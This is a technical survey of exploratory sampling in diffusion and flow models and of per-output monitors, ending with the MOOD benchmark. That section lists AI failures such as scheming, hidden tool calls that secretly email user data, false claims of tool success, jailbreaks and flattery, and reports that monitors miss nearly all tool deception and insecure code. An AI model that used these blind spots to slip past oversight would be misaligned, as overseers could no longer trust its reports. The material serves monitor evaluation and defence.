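Diffusion models and flow models turn random noise into images, molecules or other designs over many small steps. To train a diffusion model, developers add noise of varying strength to real examples, and a network learns to predict the noise. Its prediction gives the score, $s_t(x) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the distribution of examples at noise level $t$. The score points in the direction in which density rises fastest, towards likelier data. The sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step along the score while lowering the noise level. A flow model learns a velocity $v_t(x)$ instead, and its sampler follows $dx/dt = v_t(x)$ from noise to data. With the usual Gaussian noise, we can calculate the velocity from the score and vice versa, so most of the methods below work for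 both.

To get something unusual, or something that meets a condition, an operator adds a push $g_t(x)$ to the score:

$$\tilde s_t(x) = s_t(x) + w\, g_t(x)$$

The weight $w$ is the exploration strength. The push may be towards an image class, a chemical property or a less common kind of example. If the push is too strong, the sample goes off-manifold, leaving the region where the training data lie.

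### Why errors grow after a push

The network learns the score only from noisy versions of real examples. If a push moves a sample to a region where such examples are rare, the network has to extrapolate, and its output may be wrong. The next step then starts where examples are even rarer, while the sampler keeps lowering the noise level regardless.

*Temporal Alignment Guidance* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows this with data from two round clusters in a plane, centred at (10, 10) and (−10, −10), each with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers trained a small diffusion model on 40,000 points and added a pull of $-0.01x$ at each of its 100 sampling steps, which moves a sample 1% of the way to the origin. On its own, this pull would bring a point at a cluster's centre about 9 units closer to the origin. The model's output should counteract the pull, because the true score points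 back to the nearest cluster and gets stronger with distance. But we would expect none of 40,000 draws to be as far as 5 units from their cluster's centre, so by the last steps the network has had no examples from which to learn the strong correction needed there. The samples ended up at a Wasserstein distance of 6.5 from the data, which is the average distance they would have to move to match it.

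We can put an upper limit on the drift by logging the size of the push. Many samplers add fresh noise at each step, with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. If the push shifts the mean of step $t$ by $\delta_t$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{pushed} \,\|\, \text{original}) \le \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \delta_t \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

where the average is over pushed runs. Park and colleagues derive a continuous-time bound of this kind. It is the counterpart of the per-token divergence for language models, and it grows quickly with dimension. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, so shifting each by only 5% of $\sigma_t$ adds about 15 nats per step. Samplers that add no noise have $\sigma_t = 0$, so the bound tells us nothing about them.

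### Correcting the push

Temporal Alignment Guidance estimates whether a sample still looks right for its step. A small classifier learns to guess the step $t$ from a noisy example. During sampling, the program moves each sample in the direction that makes the correct step more probable, then takes the ordinary denoising step:

$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \omega_t \nabla_x \log p_\phi(t \mid x_t)$$

For a classifier that has learned the probabilities exactly, the correction equals

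$$\nabla_x \log p(t \mid x) = \sum_{k \ne t} \frac{p_k(x)}{\sum_j p_j(x)}\big(s_t(x) - s_k(x)\big)$$

Suppose there are only two steps, and samples should be normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 at the current step and 3 at the other. A sample at 0.5 gets a correction of −0.12, while a sample at 4 gets −3.5 because it looks much more like a sample from the other step. In the two-cluster experiment, the method reduced the distance from 6.5 to between 1.7 and 2.0, depending on the size of the classifier.

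Park and colleagues also tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using DPS, a standard technique that pushes samples towards a chosen class. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better.

| Strength of push | FID, uncorrected | FID, corrected | Correct class, uncorrected | Correct class, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
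| 1.0 | 217.1 | 190.4 | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| 1.5 | 269.5 | 231.9 | 51.4% | 62.3% |
| 2.5 | 334.1 | 289.7 | 41.9% | 51.9% |
| 5.0 | 384.8 | 347.8 | 29.4% | 41.0% |

Pushing harder towards a class eventually produced fewer images of that class, presumably because many were no longer recognisable as anything. The correction helped at every strength, but pushing less hard helped more. Uncorrected samples at strength 1.0 had a much better FID than corrected ones at 2.5. The researchers also tuned the correction's own strength by grid search for each task, so the results probably overstate its benefit.

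The classifier also provides a way to monitor drift called Time-Gap, which is the average difference between the step it guesses and the actual step. When Park and colleagues added random noise at every step, Time-Gap rose along with FID. But Time-Gap stops being reliable once the correction optimises it. Doubling the correction from 1 to 2 lowered Time-Gap from 41.8 to 39.0 while FID worsened from 120.9 to 132.6. Time-Gap may also miss a sample that has the right amount of noise but the wrong content, such as one that has moved from one cluster to the other.

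Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Optimal Guidance*, correct the push itself. They work with classifier-free guidance, the usual way to make an image follow a prompt, where the push $\Delta s$ is the model's score with the prompt minus its score without it. The unprompted score $s_0$ points roughly at right angles to the region where data lie, so they shrink the part of the push that lies along it. With $n = s_0 / \lVert s_0 \rVert$, the new rule is

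$$\tilde s = s_0 + \beta\left[\Delta s - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\rho}\right)(n \cdot \Delta s)\, n\right]$$

At the default $\rho = 10$, this removes 90% of the push along $n$ and leaves the part perpendicular to $n$ unchanged. If $n$ is vertical, a push of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0.4). An automatic version, Auto-MOG, also uses the model's internal features to estimate which directions are safe, and adjusts $\beta$ at each step to keep the push in proportion to $s_0$.

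With an ImageNet model called DiT-XL/2, Auto-MOG improved FID from 19.14 to 8.78. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.91. Recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover, rose from 0.35 to 0.58. So by these measures the main problem with strong guidance was a loss of variety, although the images made with ordinary guidance were also oversaturated. The gain was smaller against a well-tuned baseline on another model, Stable Diffusion XL, where the best of three ordinary guidance strengths had an FID of 25.90 and Auto-MOG had 25.10.

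The timing of a push matters as well. Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, show that adding $g_t$ to a flow's velocity leaves its distribution unchanged only if

$$\nabla \cdot g_t(x) + g_t(x) \cdot \nabla \log p_t(x) = 0$$

The first term measures whether the push spreads samples apart, and the second whether it moves them towards denser or sparser regions. The first is small for most of the run but rises sharply near the end, probably because heavy noise spreads the training examples widely. An early push therefore stays among them, while the same push near the end can leave a thin region of clean data. For this reason, the method weakens guidance over the run, and it also limits the part of the guidance that lies along the score. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, raising the guidance strength from 7 to 15 worsened FID from 35.6 to 52.7, and the method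 brought it down to 40.8. A tuned version of an older correction, APG, did better at that strength, with an FID of 37.3.

A push that met this condition exactly would leave the overall distribution unchanged, so it would add no novelty. Exploration requires some departure from the model's distribution, and a correction can only limit which kind. These three papers tested pushes towards targets such as prompts, classes and properties, so it is uncertain how well their corrections would preserve valid but unusual designs.

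### Sampling rare images on purpose

Ordinary classifier guidance favours typical members of a class. Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, reverse it and add a second term to pull the sample back. At each step the model estimates the finished image, $\hat x_0$, from the current noisy one. The sampler then changes the mean of the step to

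$$\tilde\mu = \mu - a\,\Sigma_t\, N\big(\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)\big) + b\,\Sigma_t\, N\big(\nabla_{\hat x_0} \log p(y \mid \hat x_0)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the class, $\Sigma_t$ is the model's variance, and $N$ normalises each gradient. The first term moves the noisy image away from what is typical of the class, as measured by the classifier, and the second moves the estimated image back towards the class. Neither term needs new training.

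With $a = b$, the two terms should almost cancel near the end of sampling, when $\hat x_0$ nearly equals $x_t$. Exploration would then happen mostly in the early steps, which are safer according to Esmati and colleagues. This is an inference from the formula, and the paper does not test it.

The results table most likely shows that, on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, the model without guidance had a recall of 0.63 and an FID of 2.1. The two settings of the new sampler raised recall to 0.65 and 0.67, with FIDs of 3.0 and 4.2. An earlier method that trains extra networks reached 0.68 with an FID of 5.7. So the new sampler covered slightly more of the real images than the unguided model did, but its output matched ImageNet's overall statistics less well.

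A sampler that produces more rare images should differ from ImageNet's statistics even if every image is realistic, so the worse FID does not prove that the images are worse. Precision would help settle this, but the comparison includes only FID and recall. The pull-back term is also weak protection because it uses a classifier that recognises the class, and a distorted fish can still be recognisable as a fish. At 256×256, the evidence is a visual comparison of two images from each of three classes.

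### Spreading out over what the model has learned

Instead of pushing each sample, we can fine-tune the generator to cover its learned region more evenly. De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models*, look for the distribution with the highest entropy inside the region that the original model can reach. Their method rewards the new model $q$ for samples that the original model $p$ finds surprising, and penalises it for moving away from $p$:

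$$\max_q \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\ln p(x)\right] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

This has the same form as the ESamp objective for language models, with surprise as the reward. Its solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)^{1 - 1/\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 2$, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of 2. At $\alpha = 1$, the exponent is zero, so the new model covers the whole region evenly. Below 1, it favours the least probable designs.

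Calculating $p(x)$ for an image or molecule is difficult, but fine-tuning needs only the gradient of the reward, $-\nabla_x \ln p(x)$. This is the negative of the score, which the model already provides. An algorithm called S-MEME repeats the fine-tuning, using the updated model's score each time.

This approach is weak because the region a model can reach includes its mistakes. Spreading probability evenly over that region gives a malformed molecule as much weight as a good one, even if the original model produced the malformed one once in a million samples. In high dimensions, the improbable region may also have far more volume than the probable one. The penalty cannot distinguish a rare valid design from a rare invalid one, because it depends only on the probability the original model assigned to each.

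### Adding an external verifier

A verifier can supply the missing information. *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (De Santi, Protopapas et al., 2026) defines a verifier as a function $v(x)$ that returns 1 if a design passes and 0 if it fails. A strong verifier passes all valid designs and no others, while a weak one also passes some invalid designs, so only a failing result from it is conclusive. Most chemical checks are weak at best, because each one tests only a few requirements.

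With a strong verifier the aim is global expansion, which maximises the entropy $H(q)$ over everything that passes. The solution is an even spread over all valid designs, and it doesn't depend on the original model. With a weak verifier, that would fill the new model's output with invalid designs that happen to pass. Local expansion therefore keeps the model close to the original:

$$\max_q \;\; H(q) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to } v(x) = 1 \text{ for every sample}$$

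Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q(x) \propto p(x)^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)} \quad \text{where } v(x) = 1$$

and zero elsewhere. In other words, local expansion samples the accepted region at a temperature of $1 + 1/\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes global expansion.

The Flow Expander algorithm alternates between two kinds of fine-tuning. An expansion step raises the entropy, using the reversed score as S-MEME does. A projection step then uses the verifier as a reward to remove probability from designs that fail. If the projection is exact, it gives the same distribution as rejecting every failure, but the model learns this distribution and so doesn't have to keep generating designs that will be discarded. Flow Expander also uses scores from the whole sampling run, whereas S-MEME uses only the score at the end, where the score becomes very large and unstable.

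In a two-dimensional test where the valid region was an ellipse, global expansion reached an entropy of 1.97 with 99% of samples valid. S-MEME reached 2.17 with 73% valid. Fine-tuning with the verifier and no expansion produced the same share of valid samples as global expansion, but its entropy was only 0.72. These entropies correspond to effective areas, $e^H$, of about 7.2, 8.8 and 2.1.

For molecules, De Santi and colleagues fine-tuned the flow model FlowMol on two datasets, QM9 (small molecules) and GEOM-Drugs (drug-like ones). The verifier rejected any molecule with two atoms closer than 0.975 Å. A molecule counted as valid if it passed both this test and the chemistry program RDKit's standard check for errors such as atoms with too many bonds. The diversity columns give Vendi scores for the molecules' shapes. FDC is an earlier exploration method with no verifier, and the third row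 is Flow Expander without its projection step.

| Model | QM9 diversity | QM9 validity | GEOM-Drugs diversity | GEOM-Drugs validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89 | – | 476 | 72% |
| FDC | 103 | 69% | 508 | 66% |
| Expansion only | – | – | 519 | 74% |
| Local expansion with verifier | 100 | 81% | 529 | 82% |

On GEOM-Drugs, exploring without a verifier lowered FDC's validity by six points, while local expansion raised validity by ten and also increased diversity. The expansion-only row suggests that most of this gain came from the verifier.

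The values of $\alpha$ give a misleading idea of how far the models moved. The values were 9 for QM9 and 1/9 for GEOM-Drugs, or temperatures of about 1.1 and 10. But fine-tuning stopped after five rounds on QM9 and three on GEOM-Drugs, and each round limits how far the model can move, so the GEOM-Drugs model probably stayed much closer to the original than a temperature of 10 implies. This would explain why global expansion did about as well as local expansion with a few very small steps, but got worse with larger ones. An operator should record the number and size of the rounds, because both are part of the exploration strength.

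### When the verifier is incomplete

The molecule experiment uses the distance test twice, once to train the model and again to measure the result. Some of the rise in validity could therefore come from the model learning to pass that test. Reporting the RDKit pass rate separately would show whether the molecules also improved in ways that the training did not reward.

An ordinary bond between oxygen and hydrogen is about 0.96 Å long, which is below the 0.975 Å limit. If the test includes hydrogen atoms, it rejects normal alcohols, so it isn't even a weak verifier by the paper's definition. A model could then raise its measured validity by producing fewer of these bonds or by stretching them slightly. Comparing how often these bonds occur and how long they are before and after fine-tuning would reveal this.

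A test can also pass useless designs. For example, a cloud of atoms too far apart to form any bonds would pass a minimum-distance test. This matters more the further the model expands. Suppose only 1% of the region that a verifier accepts is useful, but the original model places 90% of its samples in that useful part. Global expansion would reduce the useful share of samples to 1%, while the verifier would still pass every design.

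The molecule experiments by Park and colleagues contain a milder case, in which the target was a predicted property. They compared two methods, DPS and TFG, for steering a generator towards target values of six chemical properties. TFG came closer to the target on all six, but on four of them its molecules were less stable. Switching from DPS to TFG reduced the error for polarisability from 13.3 to 8.9, but also lowered the stability score from 28.4 to 19.2. For the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital, the error fell from 0.68 to 0.55 and stability from 30.3 to 14.6. A property predictor returns a number even for a molecule that would fall apart, so a generator can score better on the target while producing less stable molecules.

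Adding Temporal Alignment Guidance to TFG raised these two stability scores to 43.6 and 93.9 and also reduced the errors. It did little for heat capacity, where TFG alone already scored 96.2. The correction seems to help most when the push has greatly reduced stability.

Combining verifiers narrows the accepted region, because a design must pass all of them. Verifiers that fail in different ways are more useful together than several versions of one verifier. An operator should keep at least one verifier out of fine-tuning and use it only for evaluation. If the pass rate on the training verifiers rises while the rate on the held-out one falls, the model is learning to exploit the training verifiers. Local expansion with a larger $\alpha$, or fewer rounds, is then safer.

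### Constraints that we can write down

Some requirements, such as a minimum distance between atoms or a maximum size for a part, have a formula. A barrier function, an idea from control theory, can enforce such a requirement during sampling without retraining the model.

Write the requirement as $h(x) \ge 0$. The random noise at the start will usually violate it, so the barrier has to begin loose and tighten, which is why it is called constricting. Let

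$$B(x, t) = h(x) + r(t)$$

where the allowance $r(t)$ starts large enough that $B \ge 0$ for the initial noise, and shrinks to zero by the end of sampling at $t = 1$. The sampler then requires that

$$\frac{dB}{dt} \ge -\kappa B$$

for some positive constant $\kappa$. This lets $B$ fall quickly when it is large but not when it is near zero. It implies that $B(t) \ge B(0)e^{-\kappa t}$, so $B$ never becomes negative, and at the end $h(x) \ge 0$. Where the model's velocity $v$ already satisfies the rule, the sampler leaves it alone. Otherwise it adds the smallest correction that does:

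$$u = \frac{\max\left(0,\; -\kappa B - r'(t) - \nabla h \cdot v\right)}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\, \nabla h$$

Suppose two atoms must end at least 1 Å apart, so $h$ is their distance minus 1. Take $r(t) = 1 - t$ and $\kappa = 2$. If the atoms are 0.8 Å apart halfway through, $B$ is 0.3, and the rule requires their distance to grow at a rate of at least 0.4. If the model would separate them at a rate of only 0.1, the correction adds the other 0.3 by moving each atom away from the other at an extra 0.15. If they are 1.5 Å apart at the same point, the rule allows them to approach at any rate up to 1, so the correction is probably zero.

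This guarantee applies to a continuous flow. A real sampler takes finite steps and may overshoot, so the program should also check the finished design. Constraints can also conflict, so that no velocity satisfies them all. And the correction can move a sample to a place where the model's velocity is unreliable, which could produce a molecule whose atoms are the right distance apart but which is wrong in some other way. A barrier function suits hard requirements with a known formula, but most of what makes a molecule useful or an image realistic has none.

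### Measuring the drift

No single measure distinguishes a valid new design from a broken one in every case.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validity rate | Share of designs that pass a check | Faults that the check doesn't cover, and near-copies |
| Precision | Share of outputs close to real examples | Valid designs beyond the data, which count as failures |
| Recall | Share of real examples that the outputs cover | Broken outputs, and valid designs beyond the data |
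| Distance to nearest training example | How new a design is | Whether it is any good |
| FID | How well a batch matches the statistics of real images | Whether a difference comes from damage or from variety |

To calculate precision, we convert images to feature vectors and draw a ball around each real image, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. Where real examples are sparse, the balls around them are large, so a distorted rare image can still count as realistic. This is a problem for a sampler that looks for rare images.

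FID fits a normal distribution to the features of each set and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A generator that doubled the standard deviation from 1 to 2 without changing the mean would score 1 instead of 0, even if every image were excellent. FID also depends on the number of images, so only FIDs from the same test, with equal numbers of images, are comparable. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, ordinary guidance at strength 15 on Stable Diffusion XL has an FID of 22.29 in the main comparison and 26.29 in a test with 3,000 images.

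Invalid molecules can also inflate diversity scores because they can be very unlike one another. It is best to remove invalid designs before calculating diversity.

For exploration, the most informative result is the validity rate at different distances from the training data. Suppose a generator produces 600 designs close to the data (95% valid), 300 at a moderate distance (80% valid) and 100 far away (20% valid). The overall validity rate is 83%, but 80% of the most novel designs are invalid.

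## Scoring single outputs and setting the threshold

The tests in earlier sections estimate how often a sampler goes wrong, but they don't identify which outputs are bad once the system is running. To do that, a monitor scores each output and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The choice of score depends on what we want to know.

| Question | Usual score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output readable? | Perplexity under a fixed model | Fluent text that is wrong or harmful |
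| Is it familiar? | Mahalanobis distance, ensemble disagreement | Harmful text that resembles the reference texts |
| Is it safe? | Guard model | Kinds of harm absent from the guard's training data |
| Is it valid? | Verifier | Faults that the check doesn't cover |

Readability is worth checking first, because the other scores mean little when the output is noise. A verifier, where one exists, is the most direct of the four checks, but it has the same limits as for molecules.

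### Perplexity under a fixed model

To score an output, the program runs the prompt and the finished text through a fixed model once, at $T=1$ with no truncation, and calculates perplexity from the probabilities the model assigns to the output's tokens.

The fixed model can be the generator itself, as long as the exploration method isn't changing it, but the sampler's own probabilities would hide the drift. In the earlier example with a 50,000-token tail, each tail token has a surprise of 16.1 nats under the unmodified model. Under the sampler at $T=2$, it has only 10.9 nats, close to the sampler's average of 10.4 at that step, so a nonsense token looks ordinary. Truncation can hide even more. If min-p leaves only one token at every step, the sampler gives each token a probability of 1, and its text has a perplexity of 1.

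A further problem with ESamp is that its distiller keeps learning, so the same text would get different scores at different times. Scores based on hidden states should come from the fixed model too.

A monitor needs an upper perplexity cut-off to catch noise and a lower one to catch repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that after a model had repeated a sentence once, the probability of repeating it again rose in more than 90% of cases. Each repetition therefore makes the next one easier to predict, which lowers perplexity. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) measured lower perplexity as a text became more repetitive, and *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low values for degenerate text. Such loops are uncommon in current systems, but *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents one from Gemini 2.5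 Pro in the coding program Cursor.

An average over the whole text can hide both loops and noise. Suppose ordinary text averages 1.5 nats per token, a perplexity of 4.5, and a loop averages 0.05. If the last 200 tokens of a 1,000-token answer are a loop, the perplexity is still 3.4. One broken word with a surprise of 16 nats in a 500-token answer raises the perplexity only from 4.5 to 4.6. A text that is half loop and half noise can have an ordinary average.

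Scoring short windows helps reveal both problems. In a 20-token window, the broken word raises perplexity to about 9, while a window inside the loop scores close to 1. The monitor can then record the highest and lowest window scores in each text. Longer texts have more windows and therefore more chances of an extreme score, so the threshold has to be set using texts of similar length. A low-scoring window may also contain a refrain or a quotation, so counting repeated phrases is a useful second check.

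### Distance from familiar text

Perplexity is a poor measure of familiarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC news articles, then gave it Reddit stories, dialogues and articles from other publishers. They used AUROC to measure how well a score separated unfamiliar material from familiar material. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar example scores higher than a random familiar one, so a useless score gets 0.5. Perplexity scored 0.42 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which means the unfamiliar articles more often had the lower perplexity. A common failure was to give a CNN article the fluent summary "All images are copyrighted".

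A better separator was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text's hidden activations lie from those of a set of reference texts. The program reduces each text to one vector $h$, for example by averaging the last layer's hidden states over the output tokens. From the reference texts it computes the mean vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and then scores a new output by

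$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which the reference texts vary more. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a vector 5 units from the mean along the first has $D^2 = 25$, while one 5 units away along the second has $D^2 = 0.25$. Unless it is adjusted, $\Sigma$ has an inverse only when there are more reference texts than vector dimensions. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 texts for summarisation and 100,000 for translation.

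This distance raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles to 0.94. Subtracting the distance to a broad collection of web text removes part of what makes any text unusual, and it raised the AUROC to 0.96. In translation, the AUROC across nine test sets ranged from 0.34 to 0.66 for perplexity and from 0.48 to 0.94 for the plain distance.

Perplexity still partly tracked quality. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.26 for summaries of BBC articles, but only 0.07 for summaries of dialogues. Over all the summaries, the correlation was 0.30 for perplexity, 0.39 for the adjusted distance, and 0.42 for the sum of the two rankings. So the two scores complement each other, at least for models given unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues did not test familiar prompts with an unusual sampler.

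A large distance doesn't mean that an output is bad. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, found that familiarity detectors sometimes discarded sentences a model had translated well and kept ones it had translated badly. They also dispute the assumption that the activations form a single cluster. If the reference texts form two clusters, the overall mean lies between them, and an output there would look very familiar even though there may be no reference texts nearby.

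The opposite error occurs when a model has not learned the features that make something unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.54, because the classifier's training had never required it to tell dogs from cats. A language model has learned far more features than this classifier, but the distance still depends on which of them affect the chosen hidden state.

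### Ensemble disagreement

Developers can also train several classifiers on the same data with different random starting points. The classifiers should agree on familiar texts, where the data determine the answer, and may disagree elsewhere. If five classifiers give a text a 2%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 70% chance of being harmful, the spread suggests that the training data did not determine the answer for that text. The monitor can use either the variance of the scores or the highest score.

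This works only if the classifiers make different mistakes. Five copies that learned the same misleading shortcut will agree confidently on the wrong answer. Li and colleagues also object that disagreement measures uncertainty about the label, not whether the input is unfamiliar. The classifiers can disagree about an ordinary request that is ambiguous, and they may agree about a very strange one.

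### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. It reads a prompt, a response or both, and outputs a probability of harm. Unlike a familiarity detector, it is trained to detect harm, so it can catch dangerous instructions written in ordinary, fluent language.

A classifier's probabilities may be inaccurate even if it classifies well. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard models it tested but gave less reliable confidence estimates. We therefore have to use data to set the threshold, and shouldn't assume that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm or that flagging scores above 0.5 will produce a tolerable number of false alarms.

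### The MOOD benchmark

Guard models also depend on the kinds of harm in their training data. Public guard models are hard to test on new kinds because developers have already trained them on most known failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guards on a restricted set and tested them on failures they had left out. They released the benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), in May 2026.

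The guard's training set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from a public safety dataset and responses that a language model wrote at varying levels of harmful intent. Another model judged how harmful each response was. A second training set, for general instruction-following, has about 534,000 examples. The seven held-out failures are:

- jailbreaks, in which the user disguises a harmful request
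- false claims that a tool exists or that a failed tool call succeeded
- hidden tool calls, such as secretly emailing the user's data
- insecure code
- scheming, in which the model's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful aim
- extreme flattery
- attempts to control the user through harmful advice.

A language-model judge searched the training sets for examples of these failures. It found matches in at most 7.8% of sampled conversations, and usually in far fewer. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the judge.

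They tested four types of detector alongside the guard. One was an ensemble of five guards, scored by the highest of the five. Another was the perplexity of the conversation under a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The third was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's activations from those for safe training conversations. The last was an instruction-following model asked how certain it was that the conversation met a set of written principles. Apart from the ensemble, which replaces the single guard, they combined each detector with the guard by a weighted sum:

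$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce detection of familiar kinds of harm, so the held-out failures did not influence the choice. For every method, they set the threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations similar to the training data. Recall is the share of harmful conversations flagged at that threshold. The table gives the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. Its first row covers new examples of the kinds of harm in the training data, and all the averages below include that row.

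| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False tool claims | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
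| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average recall, all eight sets | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless Swahili flagged | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall from 39% to about 46%. On the seven held-out failures, recall rose from 31% to 39%, mostly because the monitor caught more jailbreaks, scheming and flattery. The monitor still missed almost all the tool deception and insecure code. Perplexity works well on flattery, where many words are unusual for the training data, but a false claim about a tool may involve only a few unusual tokens in a long conversation.

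The ensemble's average recall was 37.1%, slightly below a single guard's, because its five members gave highly correlated scores. The instruction-following model's uncertainty score raised the guard's recall to 41.2%.

Feng and colleagues also found that adding detectors to a small guard raised recall more than using a much larger guard in one of the two model families they tested. With Qwen2.5, adding both detectors to the 1.5-billion-parameter guard raised average recall from 29.3% to 36.7%, while a guard about 20 times the size reached 36.0% on its own. With Gemma, adding both detectors to the 2-billion-parameter guard raised recall from 29.5% to 34.8%, while the 27-billion-parameter guard alone reached 40.4%.

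The choice of hidden state also matters. The guard's last-token activations gave the 44.8% in the table, while those of the original Gemma model gave 39.4%, hardly better than using no distance detector.

More varied training data solved only part of the problem. When the researchers added six of the failure types to the Gemma 9B guard's training data and tested it on the seventh, recall on scheming rose from 37% to 82%, but recall on insecure code rose only from zero to 2%.

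### Why exploration sets off familiarity detectors

The Swahili test set contains 500 machine-translated safe conversations. The guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to safe conversations like those in the training data.

MOOD does not test exploratory samplers, but its results suggest that they will set off a familiarity detector, because they are built to produce unfamiliar outputs. In the earlier example of a 100-dimensional normal distribution, $D^2$ is the squared distance from the centre, and a threshold of 135.8 flags 1% of ordinary samples. The same threshold flags between 5% and 6% of samples at a temperature of 1.1, and more than 99% at a temperature of 2. Real activations won't follow this formula exactly, but a small increase in exploration strength could still cause a large rise in false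 alarms.

An output's familiarity doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) makes this distinction for self-driving cars. A car built for Europe has to handle a rare European traffic sign, even though the sign may be unfamiliar to its model, but it doesn't have to handle a Chinese one. An exploratory sampler is supposed to find outputs like the rare European sign, and the distance alone can't distinguish them from outputs like the Chinese sign.

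Changing the reference texts can reduce false alarms. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference set reduced its false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall over all eight harmful test sets stayed at 44.8%. So few are enough because adding texts that share an unusual offset from the reference mean increases the variance in that direction. If $k$ such texts are added to $n$ reference texts, the offset's squared distance can't exceed about $n/k$. With 40,000 reference texts and 20 new ones, the limit is 2,000, however large the distance was before.

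The same change also makes harmful texts with that offset look more familiar. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it doesn't measure this effect. For an exploratory sampler, adding accepted outputs to the reference set would reduce false alarms too, but could hide harmful outputs that are unusual in the same way.

Mahalanobis distance may not be the best addition for such a system, even though it gave the largest gain of any single detector. In the Swahili test, perplexity had a false alarm rate of 10.9%, compared with 1.1% for the uncertainty score. These rates may not hold for exploratory text, because higher temperatures raise perplexity directly. The uncertainty score helped much less in some smaller models, and it slightly lowered recall in the smallest Qwen model.

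### How many flags are right

When harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. If a fraction $\pi$ of outputs is harmful, the monitor has recall $r$, and it flags a fraction $f$ of acceptable outputs, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a sampler generates 10,000 outputs, 50 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 45% of the harmful ones. The last row uses the false-alarm rate from the Swahili test.

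| False-alarm rate | Harmful outputs flagged | Acceptable outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.5 | 99.5 | 18% |
| 5% | 22.5 | 497.5 | 4% |
| 98.4% | 22.5 | 9,791 | 0.2% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a reviewer reads about 122 flagged outputs to find 22 or 23 harmful ones. At 5%, the reviewer reads 520 to find the same number. These flags are still useful, since only 0.5% of all outputs are harmful. In the last row, reading outputs at random would work better than reading the flagged ones. In every row the monitor misses 27 or 28 harmful outputs, so an unflagged output may still be harmful.

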